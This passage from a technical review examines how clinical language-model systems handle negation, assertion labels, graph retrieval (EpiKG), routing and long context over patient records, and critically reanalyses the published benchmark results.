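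A patient's record is new knowledge to the model in this sense, because it is private and keeps changing after training ends. Research databases such as MIMIC may be a partial exception. A model can guess some facts about a patient, as it can with drug names, but only the record can confirm them.

The model therefore needs the record, but not necessarily as a graph. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the source text for 40 invented facts directly in the prompt, accuracy was 100%, the same as with a graph. Without either, it was 20%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work at Samyama, which makes the graph software they tested, so they had no obvious reason to favor plain text. The graph's advantage was that it needed fewer language model calls. With two questions about each fact, the graph method made 40 calls to extract the facts and then answered repeat questions by lookup, while the text method made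 80. The researchers gave the text method the right passage, so the test didn't measure how often a search would have found it.

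## What is lost when a fact is separated from how the note asserted it?

If a program builds a patient graph using only the names of the conditions and drugs in the notes, it discards the words around them. The table shows what would remain of Stinard's sentence about chest pain, a sister's heart attack and a statin.

| Stored name | What the sentence reports |
|---|---|
| Chest pain | The patient denies it |
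| Heart attack | The sister had one |
| Statin | The doctor will consider one if the patient's lipids stay high |
| High lipids | The patient has them now |

Only the last item is true of the patient today. But the four together look like a typical case of heart disease, so a model given only the list could easily describe a patient with chest pain and a past heart attack who takes a statin.

### Seven labels and three questions

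An assertion label is a tag that preserves some of the lost context. Stinard uses seven:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has it now | "has diabetes" |
| Absent | The note rules it out | "denies chest pain" |
| Possible | Doctors suspect it | "possible pneumonia" |
| Conditional | It depends on something else | "if febrile, start antibiotics" |
| Hypothetical | The note discusses a scenario | "would need dialysis if" |
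| Family history | A relative has or had it | "mother had breast cancer" |
| Historical | It was true before and may not be now | "former smoker" |

These labels mix three questions: whether the note asserts the finding, whom it concerns (the "experiencer"), and when it was true. One label can't always cover all three. For example, "no family history of colon cancer" is both a denial and a statement about relatives. Stinard's graph therefore has separate fields for the experiencer (patient or family) and the time (past, current or future).

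The boundaries between labels are also unclear. By these definitions the statin plan looks conditional because it depends on the lipids, but Stinard calls it hypothetical.

### From trigger phrases to language models

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program that detects denials using a short list of phrases. When it finds one, such as "no" or "without", it marks a finding as absent if at most five words separate the two. A second list contains phrases that look like negations but aren't, such as "gram-negative".

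Physicians labeled 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases in 1,000 sentences. NegEx caught 77.8% of the absent ones (recall), and 84.5% of the mentions it marked as absent were in fact absent (precision). Stinard gives its precision as 94.5%, but that is its specificity, the share of all other mentions that it correctly left unmarked. Half of the test sentences contained none of NegEx's phrases, so it couldn't wrongly negate anything in them, and specificity in the other half was only 82.5%.

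Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the negations that NegEx detected. It missed several cases of "no further bleeding" and similar wording because "no further" was on its list of phrases that look like negations but aren't. A patient with no further bleeding bled earlier and has since stopped, so a program needs to record time as well as negation.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007; described at greater length in a 2009 paper) extended negation detection to cover when a finding occurred and who had it. By default, the method treats every finding as affirmed, recent and about the patient. Trigger words such as "denies", "history" or "mother" change those values for the findings that follow, usually up to the end of the sentence, but other words can end a trigger's effect sooner. In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the word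 "patient" ends the effect of "mother", so the heart failure (CHF) is attributed to the mother and the chest pain to the patient.

They tested ConText on 1,620 mentions of respiratory and related conditions in 90 emergency department reports.

| Value | Mentions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Historical | 98 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
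| Someone other than the patient | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

Nearly half of the mentions were negated, so a list of findings from these reports that ignored negation would be wrong about half the time. ConText handled negation well but had trouble with time. The word "history" can refer to years, as in "history of COPD" (a chronic lung disease), or to days, as in "3 day history of shortness of breath". ConText counted a condition as historical if it began at least 14 days before the visit. The experiencer result is based on only eight mentions. ConText missed two of them because "family history" was not on its list of triggers.

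In 2010, a US research program called i2b2 ran a competition in which systems gave each medical problem one of six labels. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on clinical text, still includes the task. The i2b2 labels have no "historical" category, and "conditional" means something different from Stinard's label. It covers problems a patient has only in certain circumstances, such as shortness of breath on the stairs. So a detector's score on the i2b2 labels doesn't measure how well it would assign Stinard's.

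*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on the i2b2 test set. The scores for each label appear to be F1 scores.

| Detector | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Someone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| BioBERT, trained on the task | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
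| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| NegEx | – | 0.897 | – | – | – | – |

The overall scores overstate how well the detectors work, because a program that labeled every mention "present" would be right on 68% of the test set. "Possible" is much harder to detect, and no detector in the study scored above 0.79 on it. This weakness is serious because confusing a suspected cancer with a confirmed one could change a patient's treatment.

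The comparison also favors the trained models. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells assertion detectors, and they trained their models on examples from the same dataset, while GPT-4o had no such training. The dataset's rules also barred them from sending the original notes to a cloud service, so they replaced the medical terms first, which may have made the text harder to interpret. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of December 2026, so a current model might do better even without training on this dataset. NegEx's score is too high because it covers only the 1,978 negated mentions that matched a term NegEx had found and leaves out another 616.

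Rules remain common despite these results. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, from 2024, describes ConText as widely adopted and reports no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it. The i2b2 scores are some evidence that they do, since a rule-based detector built on principles similar to ConText's scored 0.929 on absent findings, compared with 0.975 for the trained Llama model.

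Speed is one reason to keep using rules or small models. The Llama model took 294 seconds on a data-center chip to label 100 mentions, while a small neural network with an overall score of 0.907 took three seconds on an ordinary processor. At the Llama model's speed, labeling the 12,379 mentions for Stinard's 43 patients would take about ten hours. The Llama model also did better with two sentences on each side of a mention than with the whole document.

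### What OMOP and FHIR keep

Even an accurate label is lost if the database has nowhere to store it. OMOP is a standard database layout that lets researchers run the same query on records from many hospitals. As Stinard points out, its main table of conditions excludes negated ones. This prevents "denies chest pain" from being recorded as chest pain. But if a patient has no entry for pneumonia, a researcher can't tell whether doctors ruled it out or never considered it.

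The OMOP data model can store a relative's disease in a separate table of observations. It also has an optional table for terms that software extracts from notes, with a field for whether the patient has or had the condition. That field is "no" for a denial, a relative's illness or a conditional statement, and the reason has to go in another field. A program that reads only the yes/no field would treat a sister's heart attack as if the patient had denied having one.

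In FHIR, a standard for exchanging records between computer systems, an entry for a condition can have a verification status such as "confirmed", "provisional" or "refuted", and relatives' diseases have their own type of entry. Allergy entries can have a verification status too, although Stinard writes that FHIR provides it only for conditions. FHIR can therefore represent "pneumonia ruled out" if a person or program creates that entry. Hospitals don't have to create an entry for every symptom that a patient denies, so many denials exist only in the notes.

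### How much information is lost?

Stinard measures the loss with entropy, which is higher when the labels are more varied and harder to predict:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of mentions with label $i$, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Suppose a patient's notes mention pneumonia ten times, with three mentions labelled present, six absent and one possible. The entropy is 0.52 + 0.44 + 0.33, or about 1.30 bits. If a program drops the labels and treats all ten mentions as present, the entropy falls to zero, and Stinard counts the 1.30 bits as lost information.

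Entropy measures how varied the labels are, not how many errors result from dropping them. If all ten mentions were labelled "absent", the entropy would be zero before and after the labels were dropped, so the formula would show no loss even though the program had got every mention wrong. This contradicts Stinard's claim that the loss is above zero whenever any mention has a label other than "present".

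Stinard also derives a ceiling on accuracy. If $f$ is the share of mentions that are not present, a program without labels can supposedly get at most this share right:

$$1-f$$

In the pneumonia example, $f$ is 70% and the ceiling is 30%. But a program that always guessed "absent" would get 60% right. Stinard's proof assumes that "present" is the most common label. The correct ceiling for a program that must treat every mention of a condition alike is the share of the most common label, whatever that is:

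$$\max_i p_i$$

Most facts in Stinard's graph are labeled "present", but 618 of 3,943 (15.7%) have another label. A system that gave every fact the same label would therefore be right at most 84.3% of the time. That average is a poor guide to any one condition, because doctors mention some conditions mostly to rule them out.

Both ceilings apply only to facts separated from their text. Stinard argues that retrieval systems confuse "patient denies" with "patient has". This is a real danger when a system stores bare facts, but a retrieved passage still contains words such as "no pneumonia", which a language model can read.

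A passage can still lose its context when the note is cut into chunks. If a chunk starts halfway through the family history section, it may contain "breast cancer at 52" without the heading. A chunk from a long list of symptoms that begins with "denies" may likewise omit that word. Storing the section title with each chunk would easily fix the first problem. ConText used titles similarly, applying a heading such as "Past Medical History" to the whole section.

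### Does search respect negation?

For many questions, a search doesn't need to distinguish a finding from its denial. If a doctor asks whether a patient has had pneumonia, the model should see both the notes that report it and those that rule it out. The distinction matters when the question involves negation, such as "Which scans ruled out pneumonia?" It also matters when many copies of "denies chest pain" push the one note that describes an attack out of the search results.

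Keyword search handles negation poorly because it gives common words such as "no" and "not" very little weight. The NegEx paper notes that search systems of the time usually didn't index such words. Embedding search takes them into account but can still place a statement and its denial close together.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) found that negation hurt both keyword and embedding search, and hurt embedding search only somewhat more. It tested them on general text, using documents edited to support negated claims. On a measure of how early the top 20 results covered the different points a reader needs, keyword search lost an average of 16.8% of its score, while two embedding models lost 22.3% and 24.5%. The gap nearly disappeared on a simpler measure of how many points the top 20 covered at all, where keyword search lost 21.4% and the embedding models lost 22.9% and 23.6%.

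Finding evidence against a claim can be much harder. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sasidharan, 2026) tested searches for research papers that contradict a biomedical claim. Some complex embedding-based methods had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, about the score a search would get if its first correct result always came 43rd. Sasidharan attributes the failure to embeddings that barely registered negation. But a paper can also contradict a claim without using a negative word, for example by reporting the opposite effect, so the task may test more than negation.

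Some clinical evidence comes from image search. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), a model called CheXagent searched 70 chest X-rays and often returned images showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) when the query specified that there was none. Two kinds of extra training improved accuracy on negated and mixed queries by about 10% and 15%, but slightly lowered it on positive ones.

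None of these tests searched patients' notes. ClinicalBench did, but it scored the final answers rather than the search results. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76.4% of the 110 negation questions right with embedding search and 71.8% with keyword search, a difference of five questions. This doesn't suggest that embedding search handles denials worse than keyword search, but the evidence is weak because the keyword scorer graded the answers.

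### When the label is wrong

Labels also introduce errors. Stinard's system assigns them using 122 trigger phrases, and Stinard checked 189 mentions and found that 89.4% were labeled correctly. That understates the accuracy on ordinary notes, because the sample included extra examples of rare labels. With the mix of labels in the actual graph, the same precision figures would give an accuracy of about 97%.

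But questions about uncertainty or past illness depend on the rare labels. Of the 30 mentions that the system labeled "possible", only 15 were labeled correctly. The errors were usually caused by a nearby phrase such as "likely" or "concerning for" when the physician judged the condition to be present.

The reference answers that treated "history of heart failure" as resolved seem to result largely from a step after label detection that interpreted "historical" as "resolved". Stinard also blames the label detector for these answers, but in the check, 28 of the 30 mentions it labeled "historical" were labeled correctly, and the label's definition doesn't specify whether the condition is still current.

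Researchers label the same phrase differently. In their prompt for GPT-4o, Kocaman and colleagues label "h/o bilateral DVTs" (a history of blood clots in both legs) as present. No single label suits every disease, since a clot can dissolve but chronic heart failure usually persists. Storing the original wording and date with the label would at least let the model use them to interpret it.

Errors about who has a disease (the experiencer) can be more alarming for patients. In eight ClinicalBench questions, the extraction program kept the section title "Family History" but lost the information about who had the disease. The reference answers therefore attributed a relative's disease to the patient, and in seven of the eight cases that disease was cancer. The program also made the opposite mistake, labeling a patient's own atrial fibrillation as family history.

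Stinard tested passing the experiencer label through to the graph in an earlier version of the system, which had labels but didn't route questions by type. This raised accuracy on family history questions from 63.3% to 73.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.2%, and no category got worse. The ten-point gain is only three of 30 questions, which could be chance, and the scores came from an earlier version of the keyword scorer. The change is still worth making because keeping a label the program has already extracted takes almost no work.

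## Do assertion labels and routing by question type improve answers?

An assertion label such as "absent" or "family history" helps only if the system uses it when it searches. A doctor who asks what a patient has now needs different facts from one who asks what changed between two hospital stays. EpiKG, the patient-graph system that Stinard built and tested on ClinicalBench in May 2026, therefore combines labels with routing, choosing the retrieval method by question type. With both, Claude Opus 4.6 scored eight to ten points higher than with passage search, but only one point higher than when given all the notes. The published tables also give reason to doubt that routing caused the gain.

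### Four routes through the graph

Each fact in EpiKG's graph has an assertion label, dates for when it was true and when it was recorded, and a tag marking it as past, current or future. The system finds the medical terms in a question, classifies the question by type and sends it down one of four routes.

| Route | What the system does with the graph |
|---|---|
| Change | Groups the facts by admission and lists which ones are new, gone or the same |
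| Current state | Keeps facts that are tagged current or have no end date, removes duplicates, and reports "Not Found" for any term that has no such fact |
| Historical | Keeps facts tagged past, and adds those that appear in an earlier admission but not in the latest one, which it marks "resolved" |
| Default | Follows edges two or three hops from the terms in the question and ignores facts with a low confidence score |

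Every route also retrieves passages from the notes, and each type of question has its own prompt template.

Stinard illustrates the change route with the question of which medications changed between a patient's first and second admissions. The first admission has lisinopril and metoprolol. The second has metoprolol and atorvastatin, and according to its note, doctors discontinued lisinopril. The route compares the two sets and returns atorvastatin as added, lisinopril as removed and metoprolol as continued. The latest note names all three drugs but doesn't show that atorvastatin is new, so a model given only that note can't identify it as an addition. A database can easily compare the two lists, which a similarity search doesn't do.

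The comparison is accurate only if the lists are, though. Confusion between hospital drugs and home drugs probably explains why none of EpiKG's answers to change questions was fully correct in Stinard's audit. The historical route has a similar weakness, because it would mark a patient's asthma as resolved if the records from a stay for a broken hip didn't mention it. The current-state route might not help the warfarin patient either, since the outdated October list presents warfarin as a current drug.

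### What each part added

Stinard tested the parts of EpiKG by giving Claude Opus 4.6 different information for the same 400 questions.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| No record | 21.8% |
| Passages from keyword search | 52.0% |
| Passages from embedding search | 50.8% |
| Graph without labels, and passages | 50.0% |
| Graph with labels, and passages | 46.2% |
| The same, with keyword routing | 60.2% |
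| The same, with oracle routing | 68.5% |
| All the notes | 59.2% |

Keyword routing infers the type of question from words such as "currently" or "new since". Oracle routing uses the benchmark's own category, which a system in a hospital wouldn't have. All the scores come from the keyword scorer, whose results often differed from physicians' judgments.

The passage searches were weak baselines because they retrieved little text. Keyword search returned five chunks of 512 tokens, and embedding search returned at most 6,000 characters, or very roughly 1,500 tokens. Myers and colleagues found that scores on one task were still rising when they gave their models about 8,000 tokens. Retrieving more text might therefore have narrowed the gap with EpiKG.

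The scorer matters here too. Keyword routing was marked correct on 38 more questions than embedding search, but 31 of the 38-question gain came from the five categories where the scorer looks for a typical word without checking whether the answer agrees with the reference. In the other four categories, which have 210 questions, the gain was seven.

Labels without routing lowered the overall score by 3.8 points, which could be chance. The change was small because large gains and large losses mostly cancelled out. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of correct answers.

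| Category | Questions | Graph, no labels | Labels | Labels, keyword routing | Labels, oracle routing | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | 73 | 98 | 83 | 90 | 94 |
| Historical | 50 | 21 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Current state | 50 | 27 | 15 | 33 | 35 | 9 |
| Sequence | 40 | 22 | 4 | 22 | 25 | 33 |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Change | 30 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 29 | 17 |
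| Duration | 30 | 17 | 14 | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| Family history | 30 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Conditional | 20 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **All** | **400** | **200** | **185** | **241** | **274** | **237** |

Labels raised accuracy on questions about negation from 66% to 89% but lowered it on questions about the sequence of events from 55% to 10%. Stinard attributes the drop to the labels distracting the model. The prompt contained summaries of the labels, and when asked which event came first, the model listed the types of label instead. It also took "history of depression" to mean that the depression was over. On this account, labels help the model answer questions about whether a finding is real but hinder it on questions about time, unless the system also selects evidence that suits the question.

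That is plausible, but wording could account for some of both effects. The labelled graph puts phrases such as "Absent: pneumonia" into the prompt, and "absent" is one of the words the scorer accepts for negation. An answer about sequence must contain a word such as "first" or "before", which a list of labels would lack. The labelled version also introduced the dates and the past, current and future tags, and Stinard acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the labels.

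### Did routing cause the gain?

The labelled graph produced 56 more correct answers with keyword routing than without it. Most of that gain was not on the questions that the router recognized and sent down a special route, which suggests that routing was not responsible for it.

The router recognized only 32 of the 160 questions that needed special treatment: 17 of the 50 current-state questions, 15 of the 30 change questions, and none of the historical questions. Historical questions still gained 24 correct answers. Sequence questions gained 18, although by design they take the default route, which searches the graph the same way as the version without routing. These two categories account for a net 42 of the 56 additional correct answers.

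Something other than the choice of route must have changed, most likely the prompt. If the default route's template told the model to answer the question instead of describing the labels, that change alone could have repaired most of the damage. The software may also have changed between runs. This is an inference from the published tables, and outsiders can't test it because Stinard has not released EpiKG's code.

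The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to routing. Negation, sequence and duration questions take the same route with either router, yet the two runs differ by seven, three and two correct answers.

Much of the apparent gain from routing only reversed the harm from the labels. Correct answers to sequence questions fell from 22 to 4 when labels were added, then returned to 22 with routing. Measured against the graph without labels, EpiKG with keyword routing gained 41 correct answers, not 56. Stinard's main claim is that labels help only when combined with routing, but testing that requires a version with routing and no labels, which the experiment doesn't include. Routing, or a better prompt, might work just as well on an unlabelled graph.

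Oracle routing added another 33 correct answers, but this is weak evidence for building a better router. Twenty of the 33 were on change questions, where the reference answers can't be trusted, and eight were in categories where the two routers make the same choice. That leaves five answers in 400 that perfect routing might have gained.

### Routing against all the notes

With keyword routing, EpiKG beat the full notes by four questions in 400, or one point. A software fault that saved only the first 500 characters of each answer could have had a larger effect. It truncated between 3.5% and 16% of Claude's answers, depending on the set-up. Stinard estimates that this lowered the score of the version with oracle routing by one to three points, but argues that it didn't change the rankings because every set-up had the same limit. However, the limit penalizes whichever set-up produces longer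 answers, so it could reverse a one-point lead.

EpiKG's lead comes entirely from current-state questions. It was ahead by 24 on those, while the full notes were ahead by 20 on the other questions.

The current-state scores are hard to believe. Claude got 18% of these questions right with all the notes, but 26% with no record. When Stinard gave it both the notes and the routed graph, it scored 24%, compared with 70% with the graph and retrieved passages. Three other models also scored lower with all the notes added: MedGemma 27B fell from 58% to 28%, Qwen3.5 35B from 56% to 38% and GPT-OSS 20B from 56% to 44%.

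Reading the whole record is unlikely to have left Claude less able to answer questions about a patient than reading nothing, even though long inputs distract models. A simpler explanation is that the scorer favors answers that contain the category's keywords, as EpiKG's often do. Given the full notes, Claude might answer only that the patient takes insulin for diabetes, and the scorer would fail that answer. Someone would have to reread the answers to find out how much of the difference is real.

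One comparison in the tables does favor the graph. On 240 questions from four categories, Claude scored 61% with all the notes and 70% with the same notes plus the routed graph, improving in all four. This is a fairer test of what the graph adds than most, because both set-ups included the full notes, but it still relies on the keyword scorer and probably on oracle routing. In SliceBench, where a language model graded the answers, adding the graph raised the score by only 2.2 points.

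### What the physicians compared

The strongest evidence for EpiKG comes from two outside physicians who rated answers to 50 of the questions. When an answer counted as correct only if both physicians rated it fully correct, accuracy rose from 24% without the record to 46% with EpiKG (95% interval for the gain: 5 to 32 points). When one physician's approval was enough, the gain was 10 points.

The baseline had no patient record, so this result shows that a model answers questions about a patient better when it has information about that patient, but not that labels or routing helped. No physician compared EpiKG with passage search, an unrouted graph or long context.

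The physicians also seem to have rated the version with oracle routing. In Stinard's own audit, the scorer passed all 15 of EpiKG's answers to change questions. With keyword routing, the scorer passed only nine answers in the whole category, so the audited answers can't have come from the keyword version. The outside physicians apparently rated answers from the same set as the audit.

Stinard also rated the safety of the answers in the audit. The share that were potentially harmful fell from 5.8% without the record to 2.5% with EpiKG, but 15% were misleading in both cases. One harmful answer confirmed a do-not-resuscitate order for a patient whose chart specified full treatment.

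### Other models and Stinard's case

Five other models also did better with EpiKG. The table leaves out change questions and eight others with known errors about family history.

| Model | No record | EpiKG, oracle routing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.9% | 66.0% | 43.1 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21.8% | 59.4% | 37.6 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 27.9% | 55.8% | 27.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.7% | 61.0% | 24.3 points |
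| Qwen3.5 35B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 21.3 points |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 35.9% | 56.4% | 20.4 points |

These gains are again measured against models given no patient record. With EpiKG, the models scored within about ten points of each other. Stinard considered and dropped the explanation that a good graph makes up for a weaker model, because models with low starting scores tend to gain more anyway and the scorer may not allow scores much above 70%.

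A discharge summary is a stronger baseline. On 240 questions, the routed graph with all the notes beat the summary alone by 12.5 points for Claude, 10.4 for Qwen3.5, 8.8 for MedGemma 27B and 1.7 for GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS gain could be chance, and the other gains could come from the additional notes rather than the routed graph.

Stinard anticipates several of these objections. Stinard replies that EpiKG doesn't depend on an oracle, since it beat the best passage search by 8.2 points with keyword routing, and that the scorer, a language-model judge and the physicians all favored EpiKG. Both statements are true, but the only result that all three kinds of grading support is that EpiKG beats a model with no record. On long context, Stinard argues that a model reading raw notes has to interpret each finding and answer the question at the same time, while the graph does part of that work in advance.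 That may be right, but a four-question lead is weak evidence for it.

Stinard designed the benchmark, built EpiKG and carried out the internal audit, and says readers should weigh the claims with this in mind. Stinard also founded Sulci.ai, a company exploring products based on EpiKG, although no company funded the study. Stinard says the definitive test would be a replication on a benchmark someone else wrote, but nobody seems to have published such a replication yet.

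### Choosing between retrieval and long context

A different kind of router decides whether a question needs the full text or only a few passages. Its main purpose is to save money, because processing the full text costs far more. Researchers have tested these routers on general documents, not patient records.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) introduced a simple form of routing called Self-Route. The model first tries to answer from retrieved passages and gets the full text only if it replies that the passages don't contain the answer. Full text gave better results overall, but for most questions retrieval and full text led to the same answer, including the same mistakes. Self-Route therefore came close to the accuracy of full text with far fewer tokens.

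In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between retrieval and the full text before any search. The model is given the question, the document's type, title and length, and a short extract from its beginning. It then works through a list of considerations, such as whether the answer is likely to be in one place. The table shows results with Qwen3-235B on LaRA, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Retrieval counts as the right choice unless the full text would have given a better answer.

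| Strategy | Answer quality (0 to 4) | Questions sent to full text | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 3.32 | 0% | 66% |
| Always full text | 3.46 | 100% | 34% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41% | 56% |
| Choose in advance | 3.47 | 29% | 72% |

The router, which chooses between retrieval and full text in advance, matched the quality of full text while using it for 29% of the questions. However, it correctly identified which questions need full text only six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks retrieval, and Self-Route did worse than that rule. The benefit also depends on the model. With the small Qwen3-1.7B, retrieval scored 2.70 and full text 2.13, so there was little reason to use full text.

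Self-Route was weakest on LaRA's hallucination questions, where it chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing in advance. A likely reason is that "the passages don't contain the answer" is sometimes the correct final answer, but Self-Route treats it as a failed search and goes on to read the full text. With patient records, that extra reading might be worthwhile. If a doctor asks why the clinic restarted warfarin and the search finds no restart, checking the whole record is a sensible precaution.

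Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, used the model's uncertainty instead. Their system starts to answer from retrieved passages and measures the entropy of the first $m=30$ tokens:

$$H=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{w}P_t(w)\log P_t(w)$$

Here $P_t(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to word $w$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one word at each position, and rises when the probability is spread over several words. If entropy exceeds 1.2, the system discards the answer and starts again with the full text.

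The system sent 18.2% of questions to the full text and cut costs by 70.7%. On one benchmark, it scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for always using the full text and 41.2% for simple retrieval. A classifier sorted questions by type and sent those about a whole document straight to the full text. Turning the classifier off made the system slower and more expensive but didn't change its accuracy.

That accuracy is surprisingly high for so few escalations. If the other answers were only as accurate as those from simple retrieval, escalation would have had to turn about 86% of the escalated questions from wrong to right, but the full-text model got only 58% right overall. Part of the gain probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from a reranker in the system's retrieval stage. The system also switched from Llama 4 Maverick to Gemini 2.5 Pro when it escalated, so any gain from escalation may be due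 to the different model as well as the additional text.

Neither router would transfer easily to a hospital. A patient's record contains hundreds of documents and has no single title or opening, so a router that chooses in advance would have to rely mostly on the question. A router that uses the model's uncertainty would catch some failed searches but would miss the outdated warfarin list, because nothing in the list would make the model uncertain. The best evidence for routing within patient records is still Chan and colleagues' classifier of medical specialties, which learned from examples, whereas EpiKG uses a list of keywords.

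### Agents that direct their own search

An agent doesn't need a fixed set of routes, because the model decides after each step what to look for next. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a working hospital's record database through a set of search tools. The model consistently chose the right tools and was nearly perfect on simple requests, but had more trouble with complex ones.

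Letting the model search does not reliably beat simpler methods. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, the keyword-searching agent had lower recall than filling the window with recent notes, both with Claude Opus 4.7 and with Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the drop was 0.04. The agent's design may explain much of this. Its search showed only the first 100 characters of each note, so the model often had to guess which notes to open. After each step, the system discarded the text the model had read and kept only its reasoning and draft answer. Opus also stopped after about four steps on average, although the limit was 300.

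In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) separated the effect of working in many steps from that of having to find the evidence. They tested three models on 100 invented patients in three setups. In the first, the model received the relevant chart and answered once. In the second, it received the same chart but worked as an agent. In the third, it got only a patient number and had to search with 13 tools. The table shows GPT 5.3's scores, where 1 is perfect.

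| Task | Chart supplied, one answer | Chart supplied, agent | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Summarize the chart | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
| Find evidence for a diagnosis | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| Work out the reason for a scan | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 |

Working in steps lowered GPT 5.3's score on every task, partly because a session scored zero if it used all 40 actions without producing a usable answer. Searching helped a great deal with listing diagnoses, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues conclude that agents can help when gathering evidence is the hard part.

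The diagnosis result calls for some caution. Llama 4 Scout was one of the weakest of ten models when it had to answer immediately, but it scored 0.894 as a searching agent, the best result of all. Searching alone is unlikely to turn a weak model into the best diagnostician, so the tools may have given it coded diagnoses close to the reference answer. The invented charts also contain no deliberate contradictions or documentation errors, which are much of what makes real records hard to search.

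Simple methods often do as well as complex ones on general documents too. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared two multi-stage systems with a single search that puts the retrieved passages back in their original order. Given the same number of tokens, the single search did as well or better on several benchmarks.

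Moll and colleagues' Munich study of myeloma patients has the best result for an agent on real records, and it is also some of the better evidence for treating question types differently. The agent's lead over full context grew with the difficulty of the question, from 1.0 point for looking up a single fact to 3.9 points for combining facts over time and 9.4 points for applying formal medical criteria. Only the 9.4-point lead was statistically significant.

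Most of the agent's overall lead depended on its library of instructions for particular types of question, which fits the suspicion that EpiKG's gain came from its prompts. In both systems, telling the model how to approach a type of question may matter more than changing how the system searches. However, all the questions for the Munich system came from 48 templates, which probably weren't new to it even though the test patients were. Its library might therefore help less with questions that nobody had planned for.

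The agent's mistakes were also more serious than the experts' disagreements. In one run, Moll and colleagues classified 12.2% of its answers as errors, and the experts had disagreed with each other on 13.6% of the questions. But 33 of the agent's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements. Fourteen of those 33 errors were on the simplest questions, which ask for a single fact.

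Agents have more chances to make mistakes when they also act on the record. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gave 12 agents tasks such as finding a patient's data, placing orders and writing notes, with an average of 27 tool calls per task. None could do this work reliably without supervision.

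## How can retrieval be compared fairly with long context?

A fair comparison gives one model the same questions about the same patients and changes only the text it reads. Few published tests show where a system fails. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care. Only 47 measured the search separately from the answers, and 140 tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work. A hospital choosing between retrieval and long context will probably need its own test, because the result depends on its notes, questions and model.

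### Writing the questions

Test questions should come from what staff ask. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians chat with a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, found that 30.3% of its queries were for a summary and 27.6% were for record review, such as checking whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, sorted 6,641 requests to Duke's record-search tool into overlapping categories. About 54% were for a broad summary or chart review, 31% for specific information and 21% for a pattern over time. A test with only single-fact questions would miss much of this work.

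Test questions should keep the clinician's wording, because a question that borrows a phrase from the note containing its answer gives keyword search an easy match.

The test needs enough questions of each type to report the types separately, because the overall winner can depend on the mix. Suppose retrieval scores 4 points higher than full context on simple lookups and 8 points lower on questions about change. If 80% of the questions are lookups and the rest are about change, retrieval scores 1.6 points higher overall. If only half are lookups, it scores 2 points lower. A hospital can weight the results by how often its staff ask each type of question.

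The questions should also cover evidence of different ages, measured both in days and in the number of tokens added to the record since. A two-year-old clinic note may fit easily in the context window if the patient has hardly been back, while a note from the start of a long intensive-care stay may not fit after a month.

Some questions should have no answer in the record, and some should rest on a false premise. At least two clinicians should search the whole chart to confirm that the answer is missing or the premise is false, since one person can easily overlook a note. The evaluation should report results on these questions separately.

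### Setting up the comparison

The same model should answer every question five times: with no record, with recent notes, with retrieved passages, with all the notes that fit, and with only the passages that clinicians have marked as the evidence. The instructions must be the same each time. If only one set-up includes advice on how to handle questions about change over time, a difference in the results could come from the advice rather than the choice of text.

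How much text the model should get from each method depends on what the comparison is meant to show. To show that a search finds better text than simply taking the most recent, researchers must give the model the same number of tokens from each. To show that retrieval makes a better product, they can let each method use the length that suits it, but they should then report cost and delay alongside accuracy.

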